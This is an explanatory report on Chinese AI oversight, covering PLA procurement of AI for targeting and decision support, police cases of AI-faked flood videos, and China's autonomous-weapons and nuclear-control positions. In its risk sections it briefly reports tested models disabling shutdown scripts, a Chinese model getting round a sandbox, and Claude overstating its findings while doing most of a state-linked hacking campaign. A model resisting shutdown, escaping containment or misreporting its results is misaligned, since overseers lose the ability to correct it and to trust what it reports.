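# Military AI, AI-generated misinformation and extreme AI risks in China, and whether domestic oversight can contain them

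## What are the three risks, and who regulates AI in China?

China and the United States are the two main centres of advanced artificial intelligence (AI). The Chinese government promotes AI in every industry while writing rules to limit its dangers. Three dangers have drawn particular concern: AI in weapons and military command, AI-made falsehoods that mislead the public, and future AI systems that people can no longer control. Domestic oversight, meaning the rules, tests, inspections and penalties that Chinese authorities apply at national or local level, differs greatly across the three. Some of it is strict and actively enforced, some is only advisory, and the civilian system does not cover the armed forces.

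### One case of each risk

A loitering munition is a drone with a warhead that circles over an area until it finds something to attack. An operator can choose the target from the camera picture, or image-recognition software can choose it. When the software chooses, the operator sends the drone out with a category of target, such as armoured vehicles. The software compares every object in view with what it learned in training, and the drone dives when the match is good enough. The danger is that the software could mistake a tractor for a tank, and the drone would attack it without a person checking the target.

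One documented case of deceiving the public in China came during the floods of 2026, when a social media user surnamed Wu posted a video on Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister platform, showing a night market in the southern city of Guangzhou under fast-moving water almost as high as the power lines. Police found no such flood and detained Wu, one of four people held in a batch of 25 flood-rumour cases, according to the Taiwanese news site 聯合新聞網's report *「用AI生成假淹水畫面」 陸公布25起汛災謠言案、27人遭罰*. Police said the motive was to gain attention and followers, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's report *公安部网安局公布 10 起 AI 造谣典型案例* (2026).

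It is harder to establish how much harm such videos do. In another police list from July, *打击编造传播涉汛涉灾网络谣言，公安部公布20起典型案例* (2026), seventeen of the twenty entries contain the same stock phrase about panic among local internet users. Only seven of the twenty involve AI, and the rest are recycled footage or made-up claims.

Evidence for the third risk comes largely from tests. *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), a catalogue of AI risks and countermeasures from China's national committee for cybersecurity standards (TC260), describes models that were ordered to shut down but rewrote or disabled the shutdown script and continued their task. The committee cites only industry reports and names no model or company. A year earlier, according to Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025), Google DeepMind had added the same possibility to its own safety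 rules, and some models had already plotted and deceived in test scenarios. In the summer of 2026, researchers reported related behaviour in a Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which had got round a sandbox (a sealed-off test environment) at the UK AI Security Institute, according to Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’*, which draws on Reuters. Moonshot did not answer Reuters' request for comment.

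A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model among the most capable of its time. Chinese officials have begun to set numerical criteria for such models, though for trade control and not for safety. According to CNews' *Китай ограничит вывоз технологий* (2026), a Russian report, a draft export-control list of October 2026 has three criteria: 10²⁶ computing operations in training, at least two trillion parameters (the numerical values that a model learns), and a place in the top ten of a world ranking.

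An open-weight model has parameters that anyone can download, run and modify. Chinese developers have increasingly released open-weight models. TC260 points out that users can weaken or remove the safeguards, and that the developer cannot repair every copy.

An AI agent plans and carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a web browser, while an ordinary chatbot only answers questions. Loss of control means that people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. A model that disables a shutdown script during a test is not loss of control, because the testers can still switch off the machine. An agent with access to outside networks would be harder to stop.

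### What *anquan* means

Chinese officials discuss all of this under one word, *anquan* (安全). It means both "safety" (freedom from accidents) and "security" (protection from hostile acts), so translators have to choose. The title page of Framework 3.0 uses both, with "Safety" in the document's name and "Cybersecurity" in the committee's. DigiChina's *Translation* (2019) gave the title of an earlier Chinese white paper as "AI Security". Large Chinese developers signed a pledge on AI *anquan* in December 2024 and used "AI safety and security" in the English version.

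Because *anquan* has both meanings, one policy can deal with a chatbot that invents facts, a criminal who uses AI to break into a network, and a text that questions the Communist Party's rule. The Cybersecurity Law is an example, available in English as *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026), translated by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Article 3 puts cybersecurity work under the Party's leadership and ties it to the "holistic approach to national security", a doctrine that covers politics, the economy and technology. A single sentence in Article 13 forbids inciting subversion, spreading pornography, fabricating information that disrupts social order, and infringing other people's privacy.

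Observers disagree about how much of this concern Beijing shares with other governments. In China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), the researcher Alex Colville cautions Western readers against believing that Chinese and foreign views of AI safety are converging. His main evidence is the national standard for generative AI services, which produce text, images or video. Developers must guard against 31 main risks, with breaches of "core socialist values" at the top, and keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that they update at least monthly. Sample questions sold as a supplement to the standard treat advocacy for human rights as a possible threat to state power. CSET's translators also thought that the 2024 draft, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (Draft for Feedback)*, dealt primarily with content the Party finds objectionable,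 though their examples include bullying and copyright infringement as well as criticism of one-party rule.

Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, accept that control of political content has been the main driver of China's binding AI rules, but they also find growing attention to loss of control and weapons of mass destruction in the 2025 edition of the framework. These findings are compatible because political content is covered by rules that a company must satisfy before it launches a service, whereas loss of control appears mainly in guidance. Officials use the same word for both concerns, so a foreign reader can tell little from the word alone about which one an official means.

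### Who is responsible for what

No single agency is in charge of AI as a whole. According to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, a survey for lawyers, existing regulators each oversee AI in their own field, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) coordinates them. The CAC regulates online content and public AI services. It led the drafting of most AI-specific rules and runs registration, in which it assesses and records public generative AI services before launch. It is also a Party body and issues some orders under its other name, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission.

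Provincial and city internet offices carry out those orders. On 23 July 2026, the central office and the Ministry of Emergency Management issued a notice on false disaster reports that listed five kinds of abuse, including technical forgery. Local offices then had to search for such material and press platforms to improve their content review and account management, according to the Singapore newspaper report *中国公安部公布15起涉灾谣言案 当中涉利用AI生成* (Lianhe Zaobao, 2026).

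The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology promotes the AI industry and also helps write technical standards and the rules for ethics review, two roles that can conflict. Its technical work now includes testing. *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* (Chen, 2026) describes a state-led project to build a common set of safety tests for large models, with data leaks and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) among the concerns.

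The Ministry of Public Security, the national police, pursues AI-enabled fraud, deepfakes, cybercrime and false reports such as the Guangzhou video. According to ministry figures reproduced by IT之家, police handled more than 170 cases of AI-generated rumours in the first half of 2026 and acted against more than 190 people.

The Ministry of State Security, the civilian intelligence service, is not on Legal 500's list of AI regulators, but Article 30 of the Cybersecurity Law requires network operators, including anyone who provides services over a network, to give technical help to national security agencies and the police. The ministry's interest in AI extends to foreign systems. Its minister, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that advanced American models could pose serious risks to China's critical information infrastructure.

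TC260 writes standards, and other bodies punish violations. It works under the CAC's guidance, and the CAC's data and technology centre helped draft Framework 3.0, according to the official notice in Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026). Several other agencies have narrower roles. For instance, the market regulator acts against misleading claims about AI products, and the commerce and science ministries drew up the export-control draft.

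Civilian regulators, such as city internet offices, can press platforms over fake disaster reports, but they do not supervise the military or the software in its drones. The People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, answers to the Communist Party through the Central Military Commission, the Party and state body that commands it. Article 79 of the Cybersecurity Law leaves the protection of military networks to separate rules from that commission. The generative AI rules do not cover military systems either, because they apply to services for the public and exclude research and development that the public cannot use.

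### Which rules bind

Chinese authorities use six kinds of instrument against AI risks. The table ranks them by legal force.

| Instrument | Who issues it | Legal force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | National People's Congress (the legislature) or its Standing Committee | Binding, with penalties | Cybersecurity Law |
| Departmental measures | CAC, often with ministries | Binding, below the law | Interim measures on generative AI services |
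| Mandatory standard (GB) | Standardisation Administration | Binding on technical detail | GB 45438-2025, on labels for AI-made content |
| Recommended standard (GB/T) | Standardisation Administration | Voluntary on paper | Basic safety requirements for generative AI services |
| Framework | TC260 | Guidance only | AI Safety Governance Framework |
| Campaign | CAC, police or both | No new duties; a drive to enforce existing ones | CAC campaign of April 2026 |

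A law's formal rank is a poor guide to its practical weight. Under Article 69 of the Cybersecurity Law, an operator that fails to stop the spread of prohibited information, with exceptionally severe consequences, faces a fine of 2 million to 10 million yuan (about $300,000 to $1.5 million) and can lose its licence. But Article 20, the provision on AI that legislators added in 2025, only commits the state to support research, improve ethical norms and strengthen risk monitoring and supervision. Developers have to look in the departmental measures and the standards to find out what to do.

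A recommended standard becomes hard to avoid when the CAC uses it to judge a service before launch, as China Media Project says it does. It is uncertain how far the standard binds companies in practice. In CSET's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, the translators of the final text doubt that the stricter provisions can be enforced in such a competitive and fast-changing industry. Even the framework may influence companies. Wen Yuheng, a legal scholar at China University of Political Science and Law, called it a ruler that regulators can use to measure companies, in a state television interview reprinted in 华侨网's *新闻1+1丨人工智能安全治理，再升级！* (2026).

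The table lists campaigns last because they create no duties, but many companies are probably most likely to meet an inspector during one. In April 2026 the CAC targeted services that had skipped registration, reviewed content poorly or left off the required labels.

Directions from the Party leadership influence every kind of legal instrument, although they do not belong in a ranking of them. In 2025 the leadership called for "technology monitoring, early risk warning, and emergency response systems". The newsletter AI Safety in China counted this among the most specific language on AI safety in any high-level document up to then. TC260's Framework 3.0 uses nearly the same wording.

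Regulators have added to this body of rules piece by piece, usually after a new technology had reached the public:

- 2022: measures on recommendation algorithms, the software that chooses what users see, take effect.
- 2023: measures on "deep synthesis", which includes deepfakes and cloned voices, take effect.
- August 2023: interim measures on public generative AI services take effect.
- September 2024: TC260 publishes version 1.0 of the AI Safety Governance Framework.
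- September 2025: labelling measures and their mandatory standard take effect; TC260 publishes version 2.0.
- November 2025: the recommended safety standard for generative AI services takes effect.
- January 2026: the amended Cybersecurity Law, with its article on AI, takes effect.
- March 2026: trial measures on ethics review of AI take effect.
- April 2026: the CAC begins its campaign against unlawful AI applications.
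- May 2026: the CAC, the economic planning agency and the industry ministry issue a policy on AI agents.
- July 2026: measures on AI companions that imitate human personalities take effect.
- September 2026: TC260 publishes version 3.0 of the framework.

Most of the binding entries concern what AI services show to the public or how they treat their users, areas where the CAC already had authority. It has used that authority to hold companies back at least once, in 2023, when Chinese developers delayed their chatbots for months while the CAC finished its rules. On 3 November 2026 Wang Ruomeng of the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning agency, announced plans for faster lawmaking and for safety standards covering models from development to use, according to Báo Mới's *Trung Quốc dự định ban hành bộ tiêu chuẩn về quản lý AI*, a Vietnamese report. A general AI law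 is on the legislature's work plan, but no draft has been published. The promised standards are for companies, however, and Sheehan and Singer judged in 2025 that Beijing still gave development more weight than risk, in practice as well as in rhetoric. It is an open question whether Beijing will build safeguards strong enough for all three risks, including the military one.

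## How does the Chinese military use AI?

The PLA is trying out AI across much of its work, from translating Ukrainian documents to tracking submarines. Its public purchasing notices describe thousands of projects, most of them small. There is much less evidence that troops already rely on the resulting systems.

### Intelligentized warfare, step by step

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation in three stages. Mechanisation brought in modern machinery, informatisation connects units through networks and data, and intelligentization (智能化) adds AI. Intelligentized warfare is the PLA's term for war in which AI shapes sensing, decisions and weapons. *China's Military AI Wish List* (2026), a CSET study by Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, explains that in practice the PLA is working on the second and third stages together.

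PLA theorists expect to win through "system destruction warfare", which means paralysing an enemy by hitting its communications, sensors and command posts. The attack has to come quickly, before the enemy relocates its mobile radars and repairs its damaged networks. Researchers at RAND, an American policy institute, read more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers related to the PLA. They concluded that the PLA intends to use AI to strengthen its "kill chains", the steps from finding a target to attacking it and checking the result.

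If a foreign warship approached Taiwan, the PLA would first have to find it. Satellites, drones, radar and sonar produce more data than analysts can look through, but recognition software can pick out the few images that may contain a ship. The PLA hopes to spot the ship before it changes course. Its units have asked for software that detects camouflaged targets, removes background clutter from sensor readings and identifies submarines by their sound. Detecting unusual sounds requires a record of normal ocean conditions, so units have also ordered data projects on underwater noise, salinity and temperature. The software can miss targets or raise false alarms. A model trained on clear peacetime images may fail in fog or when the enemy uses a decoy.

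The next use is data fusion, in which software merges reports from many sensors into one picture. Probasco and colleagues found requests to combine data from drone cameras and thermal imagers with data from military, civilian and even foreign-owned satellites. This saves time for analysts, who would otherwise compare the reports by hand. But the software may count one ship twice, or attach a warship's radio signal to a fishing boat nearby. Such mistakes are hard to notice because the commander sees a single mark on a map and may not know that it depends on one weak reading.

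A decision-support system then suggests what to do, such as which unit should respond and with what. Reuters reported in October 2025 that researchers at Xi'an Technological University had used DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. This is the researchers' own claim about simulations, which can rest on wrong assumptions about the enemy. Staff who receive a plan in under a minute also have less opportunity to look for such mistakes.

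Some of the requested systems would advise on politics as well as tactics, using news, social media and business data to predict unrest and international tension. An opponent could plant false reports for such a system to collect, or the system could mistake a routine exercise for preparations to attack. Probasco and colleagues warn that relying too heavily on these tools could raise the risk of miscalculation and escalation.

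In the last step, the system passes the target to a weapon. The PLA wants to shorten the delay between detecting a target and firing, and to let one command post direct many weapons. One request was for a system that could control more than 80 aircraft at once from over 200 miles away. An operator with 80 aircraft can hardly examine every target, so an error from an earlier step may reach the weapon uncorrected. Software can also judge from drone images whether a strike succeeded. If it wrongly reports that the target survived, the PLA may attack again unnecessarily.

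Most of the targeting requests in the CSET sample concern finding, identifying and tracking targets. A few concern damage assessment, and the researchers found no requests for major weapons systems. Public documents therefore cover the software that prepares an attack in more detail than weapons that choose their own targets.

### How civilian technology reaches the PLA

China's state-owned defence groups have long struggled to develop the software that intelligentization requires. The PLA therefore turns to civilian suppliers under military-civil fusion, a policy of drawing civilian firms and universities into defence work. The policy grew out of a 1978 reform in which Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence companies to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced its present form in 2007, and Xi Jinping made it central to his defence programme. Officials now use the term less often in public, but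 *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) found no sign that its goals had changed.

A PLA unit often begins a purchase by publishing a notice that describes what it wants, and companies, institutes and universities submit bids. Many notices require bidders to have operated for at least three years, which shuts out start-ups. The PLA then publishes an award notice with the winner and usually the price. Suppliers often have only three to six months to deliver.

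Public records usually don't show what happens after delivery. A unit may test the product and reject it, ask for changes, or put it into service. It may also place a larger order in secret, since a supplier that does well on a public contract can gain access to invitation-only ones. A small public contract may therefore be a failed experiment or the first step toward much larger purchases.

iFlytek Digital, a speech and language company, won 20 AI-related contracts through this process in 2023 and 2024, including one for speech processing and translation and another for decision support. It was once a subsidiary of the well-known voice-recognition company iFlytek, which reportedly sold its stake in 2021 to a group of iFlytek executives. McFaul and colleagues count iFlytek Digital as non-state because it reports no state ownership, but it is hard to say how independent such a company is.

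Universities take part too. Northwestern Polytechnical University in Xi'an, one of seven universities with close ties to the defence industry, won 33 AI-related contracts. One, worth about $167,000, was for a decision and control system that combines human and machine input.

A PLA unit or one of its contractors can also download an open-weight model and run it on a closed network, which requires no contract with the developer. The developer may never learn of this and cannot refuse. The CAC's registration process would not detect it either.

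### What the purchasing records show

Three CSET studies used Chinese purchasing documents to examine the PLA's interest in AI. The first is now mainly of historical value because it covers a period before chatbots and the language models behind them became widespread.

| Study | Documents | Period | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSET, 2021 | 343 AI-related equipment contracts, from more than 66,000 purchasing records | 2020 | Predates today's language models |
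| McFaul and colleagues, 2025 | 2,857 notices of awarded contracts | 2023–2024 | No classified contracts; over a quarter of notices give no price |
| Probasco and colleagues, 2026 | More than 9,000 requests for bids | 2023–2024 | No information on whether a product worked or entered service |

In the 2020 records, command systems and automated targeting software were the least common purchases among seven types of AI. Most of these systems seemed to support human decisions, and the researchers saw no particular interest in autonomous killing or automated nuclear launch. CSET estimated at the time that the PLA spent more than $1.6 billion a year on AI, according to CBS News' *China's military equipment spending surges past Pentagon's, new report says*.

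The award notices from 2023 and 2024 together total only $535.5 million. This total leaves out secret contracts and notices without a price, and the two studies used different samples, so the figure does not show that spending has fallen. The PLA's publicly recorded purchases rose by about 20 per cent, from 1,039 AI-related award notices in May to December 2023 to 1,249 in the same months of 2024, although the study itself gives the rise as 16 per cent.

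McFaul and colleagues looked most closely at the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts. The 243 companies among them that reported no state ownership won 764 contracts, more than state-owned companies or research institutions. Two-thirds of these 243 companies were founded after 2010. Partly because of these numbers, some people believe that private technology firms now drive Chinese military AI.

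State-owned companies in this group won contracts worth $242.9 million, compared with $100.8 million for companies without declared state ties, and their average contract was more than four times as large. The biggest winner among them, China Electronics Technology Group, won 90 contracts and has supplied the armed forces with radar and command systems for years. Military-civil fusion has brought in many new suppliers, but the old defence groups still get the larger contracts. Companies are labelled as having "no state ownership" based on what they publish about themselves, and the researchers expect that many of them have informal or hidden links to the state.

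Probasco and colleagues' study of requests for bids gives a better idea of how the PLA wants to use AI. It found a strong interest in detecting ships, submarines and satellites, where the PLA wants to reduce American advantages. Other requests covered cyber defence, the security of military bases, the surveillance of individuals and psychological operations. Low budgets and short deadlines suggest that many projects were prototypes and the PLA may not have expected all of them to succeed.

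Readers cannot check some of this because the original notices are no longer online and the researchers left out references to individual documents due to their sensitivity. The researchers used a language model to help select and translate the notices, then checked some of the results by hand. They did not count requests by military task because many notices were too vague or covered several tasks. The study therefore does not show, for example, what share of the PLA's AI projects concerns targeting.

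### DeepSeek and other commercial models

DeepSeek appears often in recent tenders. The Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* counted dozens of purchasing documents for tools based on the company's models over six months in 2025. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that Reuters saw a dozen such tenders from that year and only one that mentioned Qwen, Alibaba's rival model. BusinessWorld, a Philippine newspaper, noted in its version of the story that Reuters could not verify all the tenders Jamestown had seen. DeepSeek did not answer Reuters' questions about military use.

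Chinese military units have requested AI for tasks ranging from office work to combat. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* (McFaul and Bresnick, April 2026) describes an August 2025 request for a DeepSeek-based system that would translate, answer questions, write documents, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another unit wanted DeepSeek to help command a group of unmanned vehicles. A unit in Anhui province asked for a cyber training range (a closed network for practising attack and defence) that could work with DeepSeek and other large models.

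Two committees of the US House of Representatives later reported on a similar notice, dated 10 July, which sought the same two functions, "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). The two notices may belong to the same project, so they should not count as separate cases without further evidence. The committees also cited an October 2024 notice seeking models from the Beijing developer Zhipu for a military office network, and a January 2026 notice seeking command-system servers that could run both DeepSeek and Qwen. They did not identify any live operation in which the PLA had used DeepSeek.

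Patents and research papers are even less direct evidence of battlefield use. Recorded Future (2025), an American threat-intelligence company, found a December 2024 patent application in which a state-owned defence institute proposed training a military language model on intelligence from spies, intercepted signals, satellite images and public sources. Applicants do not always build what they seek to patent. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 academic papers and patents, which found that researchers at military and security-linked institutions had used the outputs of OpenAI and Anthropic models to train Chinese ones, a method called distillation. These documents are evidence of laboratory work, and they show how American technology can reach Chinese defence research without any sale.

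A few companies already offer finished products. *An Analysis of China's First Military LLM*, a blog post by chinatechnosphere, reports that DataExa launched a military language model called Tianji in 2023. The company advertises it for planning missions, allocating forces and compiling intelligence. The post also reports that Tianji has a user connected with the PLA. If that is correct, the model is in use, which a tender alone cannot show, but a single blog post is weak evidence for this.

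McFaul and Bresnick go further than this evidence allows when they write that the PLA is "deploying" commercial models, and they concede later in the article that public tenders cannot support comprehensive claims about adoption. They argue for tighter restrictions on chip exports, and their article appeared two days before a House committee was due to discuss bills on the subject. This helps explain their emphasis, but it is no reason to doubt the documents they quote.

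The other half of the two researchers' argument is about chips. In May 2025, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 processors, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China, for research that also used DeepSeek and Qwen models. The researchers mention hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of the security risk. Many PLA notices do require domestic technology, and Reuters found PLA affiliates using Huawei chips. But in November 2026, an American congressional commission again reported that the PLA was seeking Nvidia's best products, according to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI*. The PLA appears to want domestic chips for security and American ones where the domestic chips are too slow.

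### Doubts inside the Chinese military

Chinese defence experts are less confident about military AI than the tenders might suggest. *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), by Sam Bresnick of CSET, reviewed dozens of Chinese-language journal articles and found that these experts saw serious technical obstacles. Many of their worries concern data. The PLA has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data for training models. Exercises supply some data, but troops in an exercise follow a plan that a real enemy would try to disrupt.

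The lack of combat also makes testing difficult. Engineers can measure how often a program recognises a ship in stored images, but it is much harder to find out how it would perform while an enemy jams its sensors and feeds it false signals. Probasco and colleagues note that Chinese scholars often write about the difficulty of keeping networks secure in wartime. An intruder who alters a network's data could mislead every system that uses them.

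A neural network does not give reasons that a person can check, so a commander who receives its recommendation to attack may not know whether it is based on good intelligence or a chance pattern in the data. If the commander distrusts the recommendation, the staff will repeat the analysis and lose the time that AI was supposed to save, but if the commander trusts it too much, nobody will catch its mistakes.

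The PLA's leaders lack confidence in their officers' judgement, and Probasco and colleagues believe this is one reason for the PLA's interest in decision-support systems. But an officer who makes poor decisions alone is probably also bad at telling when a computer is wrong. Software could help such officers with routine choices while making unusual situations more dangerous.

These doubts may slow the adoption of AI, because commanders have reason to avoid weapons that might fail or hit friendly troops. But they do not amount to oversight, since an army that worries about reliability will want better systems and may use them more freely once they work.

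### The GTG-1002 espionage campaign

Cyber operations are the area in which a company has reported actual use of AI by a group it linked to the Chinese state. In November 2025 Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, said it had detected an espionage campaign two months earlier by a group it named GTG-1002. It said with "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group, but did not publicly tie it to the PLA, and China's civilian intelligence service also has an interest in such work. The group targeted about thirty organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a small number of them.

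Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work of carrying out the campaign, but this does not mean that it planned the campaign or decided on its aims. People chose the targets and stepped in at about four to six important decisions in each operation. Anthropic also acknowledged that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented login details that did not work, so human operators still had to check the results.

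Several security researchers were sceptical of Anthropic's report. Anthropic had not published the technical traces that other defenders normally use to confirm an attack, and critics questioned whether the AI had achieved much that existing hacking tools could not. Some also thought the report was partly marketing, because it presented Anthropic's model as both very capable and well guarded. A spokesman for China's foreign ministry said he was not aware of the specifics and that China opposed hacking.

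The evidence for who ran the campaign and how much of it was automated thus comes largely from Anthropic, which had access to the group's conversations with Claude but has not let outsiders examine them. If Anthropic is right, the case also reveals a gap in Chinese controls. Claude is a foreign model that Anthropic does not offer in China, so Chinese testing and registration requirements would not have applied to it. And if the Chinese state sponsored the campaign, Chinese police had little reason to look for the people behind it.

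### Comparison with the United States

The American military wants many of the same things, and each side points to the other as a reason to hurry. The Pentagon already has a decision-support system, Maven Smart System. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a strategy that treats moving too slowly as a greater risk than moving imperfectly, although the budget did not match it, according to The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*. American companies lead in the most advanced models, while the PLA may be quicker to try out civilian products. Hvylya's *China's Defense AI Experiments Move Faster Than the Pentagon Can Procure* reported that the CSET researchers have described American defence purchasing as glacial. Beijing gives civilian firms subsidies and tax breaks to adapt their products for military use, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement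 documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Spending figures can support either side's fears. A Washington consultancy estimated that the PLA spent $158 billion on military equipment in 2024, about $6 billion more than the Pentagon, but a Swedish institute put total American military spending in 2025 at $954 billion against China's $336 billion, as CBS News reported. Neither comparison shows how much was spent on AI. Supporters of the arms-race argument say that neither country can risk being cautious while the other presses ahead. The tenders support part of that argument, since the PLA is clearly experimenting fast and has American forces in mind. But they contain no test results, so they cannot show that Chinese systems work as well as American ones, or that the United States would lose its lead by being cautious.

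## What limits China's military use of AI?

China's civilian AI rules do not apply to the PLA, and outsiders know little about the rules the military sets for itself. Apart from the general law of war, the public limits on the PLA's use of AI are statements by Chinese diplomats and understandings between the Chinese and American presidents, none of which are legally binding.

### The military exemption

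Article 2 of the interim measures on generative AI exempts systems that the public cannot use. The CAC assesses a company's public chatbot before launch, but it has no power under these measures to examine a version the company sells to the PLA for a closed network.

The Cybersecurity Law leaves military networks to the Central Military Commission, but network rules cover keeping intruders out, not whether a drone may choose its own target. The commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, also commands the forces that want the new weapons. PLA engineers who thought a targeting program was unreliable could tell their superiors, but no civilian AI regulator could act on the complaint.

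Little is public about how the PLA reviews and tests AI. In the official English version of its November 2025 arms control white paper, the government highlights "the necessity to establish a quality control system and risk response mechanism", but it is unclear from this wording whether either exists yet. It also mentions teaching soldiers about the ethics and security of AI. The white paper's section on military AI does not give an error rate that would keep a weapon out of service or name a body that could reject one.

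As a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, China must determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful before adopting it (Article 36). States do not have to publish the results, so foreign governments cannot tell how strictly the PLA reviews software that selects targets.

The Party also has its own reasons to keep people in charge. It insists on commanding the army, and a weapon that started a fight without an order would weaken that command. In the white paper, the government says it wants human control "to prevent unauthorized actions". This concern may restrain the PLA more than any diplomatic statement does, but it matters most for decisions that could start a war, and much less for choosing a drone's targets once a war has begun.

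### What Chinese diplomats have promised

China has presented most of its views on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. In December 2021 it submitted a broad statement on military AI, the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021). The ministry wrote that humans must control weapon systems, that "efforts must be made to ensure human suspension at any time", and that people must bear final responsibility for what the weapons do. It also asked countries to train operators, avoid using risky technologies too early and not seek absolute military advantage.

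Nearly all of this is advice about what "countries need to" do. China does not say which of its own weapons meet these conditions or how it would prove that they do. Some of the advice targets other governments' trade policies. The ministry objects to "overstretching the notion of national security" and to man-made barriers in science and technology, which is how Beijing usually describes American export controls.

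China's 2025 arms control white paper has a chapter on emerging fields, which covers AI, outer space and cyberspace. The 1995 and 2005 white papers had no equivalent, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *The PRC's Expanding Arms Control Agenda*. The government states that China "does not and will not engage in any AI arms race", but the same sentence says that China is advancing its "military intelligence", meaning intelligentization, in line with global military trends and its own security needs. Two rivals that both keep up with global trends may be in an arms race even if they deny it, and the white paper gives no criteria for distinguishing keeping up from racing.

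### The five criteria for an unacceptable weapon

Chinese diplomats were more precise in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022). They divided autonomous weapons into "unacceptable" ones, which a treaty should prohibit, and "acceptable" ones, which each country should regulate in its own way. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

- Lethality: it carries enough explosive, or has other sufficient means, to kill.
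- Autonomy: no human intervenes in or controls any part of the task.
- Impossibility of termination: nobody can stop it after it has started.
- Indiscriminate killing: it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- Evolution: it learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expected.

The loitering munition described earlier, which searches an area for armoured vehicles, shows how the criteria work. Suppose the PLA has two versions. The operator of the first can cancel an attack over a radio link until the last moment. The second has no such link, so it cannot receive orders after launch. Both use recognition software that does not change during the flight.

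| Criterion | Drone with an abort link | Drone without an abort link |
|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Met | Met |
| Autonomy | Not met: the operator can step in | Probably met after launch |
| Impossibility of termination | Not met while the link works | Met |
| Indiscriminate killing | Not met: it looks for armoured vehicles | Not met, for the same reason |
| Evolution | Not met: the software does not learn in flight | Not met, for the same reason |

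The first drone has one of the five characteristics and the second has three. China proposed banning only weapons "with all of the five characteristics", so neither drone would be banned. The second would remain legal even if it misidentified a tractor as a tank and killed the farmer, because a weapon designed to target tanks does not attack regardless of target, even when it makes a mistake.

The second drone is not "acceptable" either, because nobody can suspend it. China defined acceptable weapons as ones that are always under human control and that people can suspend at any time. The paper therefore neither bans this drone nor approves it. Many of the hardest cases are likely to fall into the same gap between the two categories, since an army at war has good reasons to want a drone that keeps working when the enemy jams its radio.

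Jamming also makes the first drone harder to classify. If it loses contact with its operator, it may turn back, destroy itself or carry on with the attack. If it carries on, it behaves just like the second drone. The working paper has no rule for this situation. A treaty could require every such weapon to break off its attack when it loses contact.

The PLA would probably give up nothing it wants by accepting a ban on weapons that meet all five criteria, because such a weapon would be of little use to any army. It would attack its own side as readily as the enemy, nobody could call it off, and its abilities would change in ways its makers had not foreseen. The law of war also already forbids attacks that make no distinction between soldiers and civilians.

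Some arguments support China's position. Many ordinary missiles also cannot be recalled after launch, so a ban based on that criterion alone would cover weapons that armies have used for decades. China pointed out that a reconnaissance drone can fly itself without endangering anyone, and that autonomy in one part of the kill chain need not lead to indiscriminate attacks. It also qualified its list of five characteristics with the phrase "include but not limited to". This might allow negotiators to ban more kinds of weapon, but it might also allow a sixth condition that would make the ban narrower still.

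Observers at the talks noticed that the approach was unusual. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 10, No. 6* describes the five characteristics as a package and contrasts them with other states' proposals. One of those proposals would ban lethal weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command. This ban is also narrow, since a commander who launches a drone could claim to be the chain of command, but unlike the five characteristics, it does not require that the weapon be able to teach itself new abilities.

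### Human control of nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. They also agreed to develop military AI prudently and responsibly. People's Daily Online's *外交部发言人全面介绍中美元首利马会晤情况* (2024) gives the Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson's account of the meeting, and Báo Gia Lai's Vietnamese report *Mỹ và Trung Quốc tuyên bố nhất trí duy trì sự kiểm* reports that the White House announced the agreement in matching language.

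This remains the clearest of the commitments because it concerns a single decision and both sides put it in writing. It was also easy to make, because no leader wants to hand over the power to start a nuclear war, and CSET's study of PLA purchases in 2020 had found no particular interest in automated launch.

The commitment covers the decision but not the information behind it. If early-warning software mistook a satellite launch for an incoming missile, a leader with ten minutes to respond might order a nuclear strike. A human would have made the decision, as the two presidents promised, but based on the software's error. To prevent this, the two governments would also need to limit the use of AI in warning systems, for example by requiring confirmation from a second, independent source.

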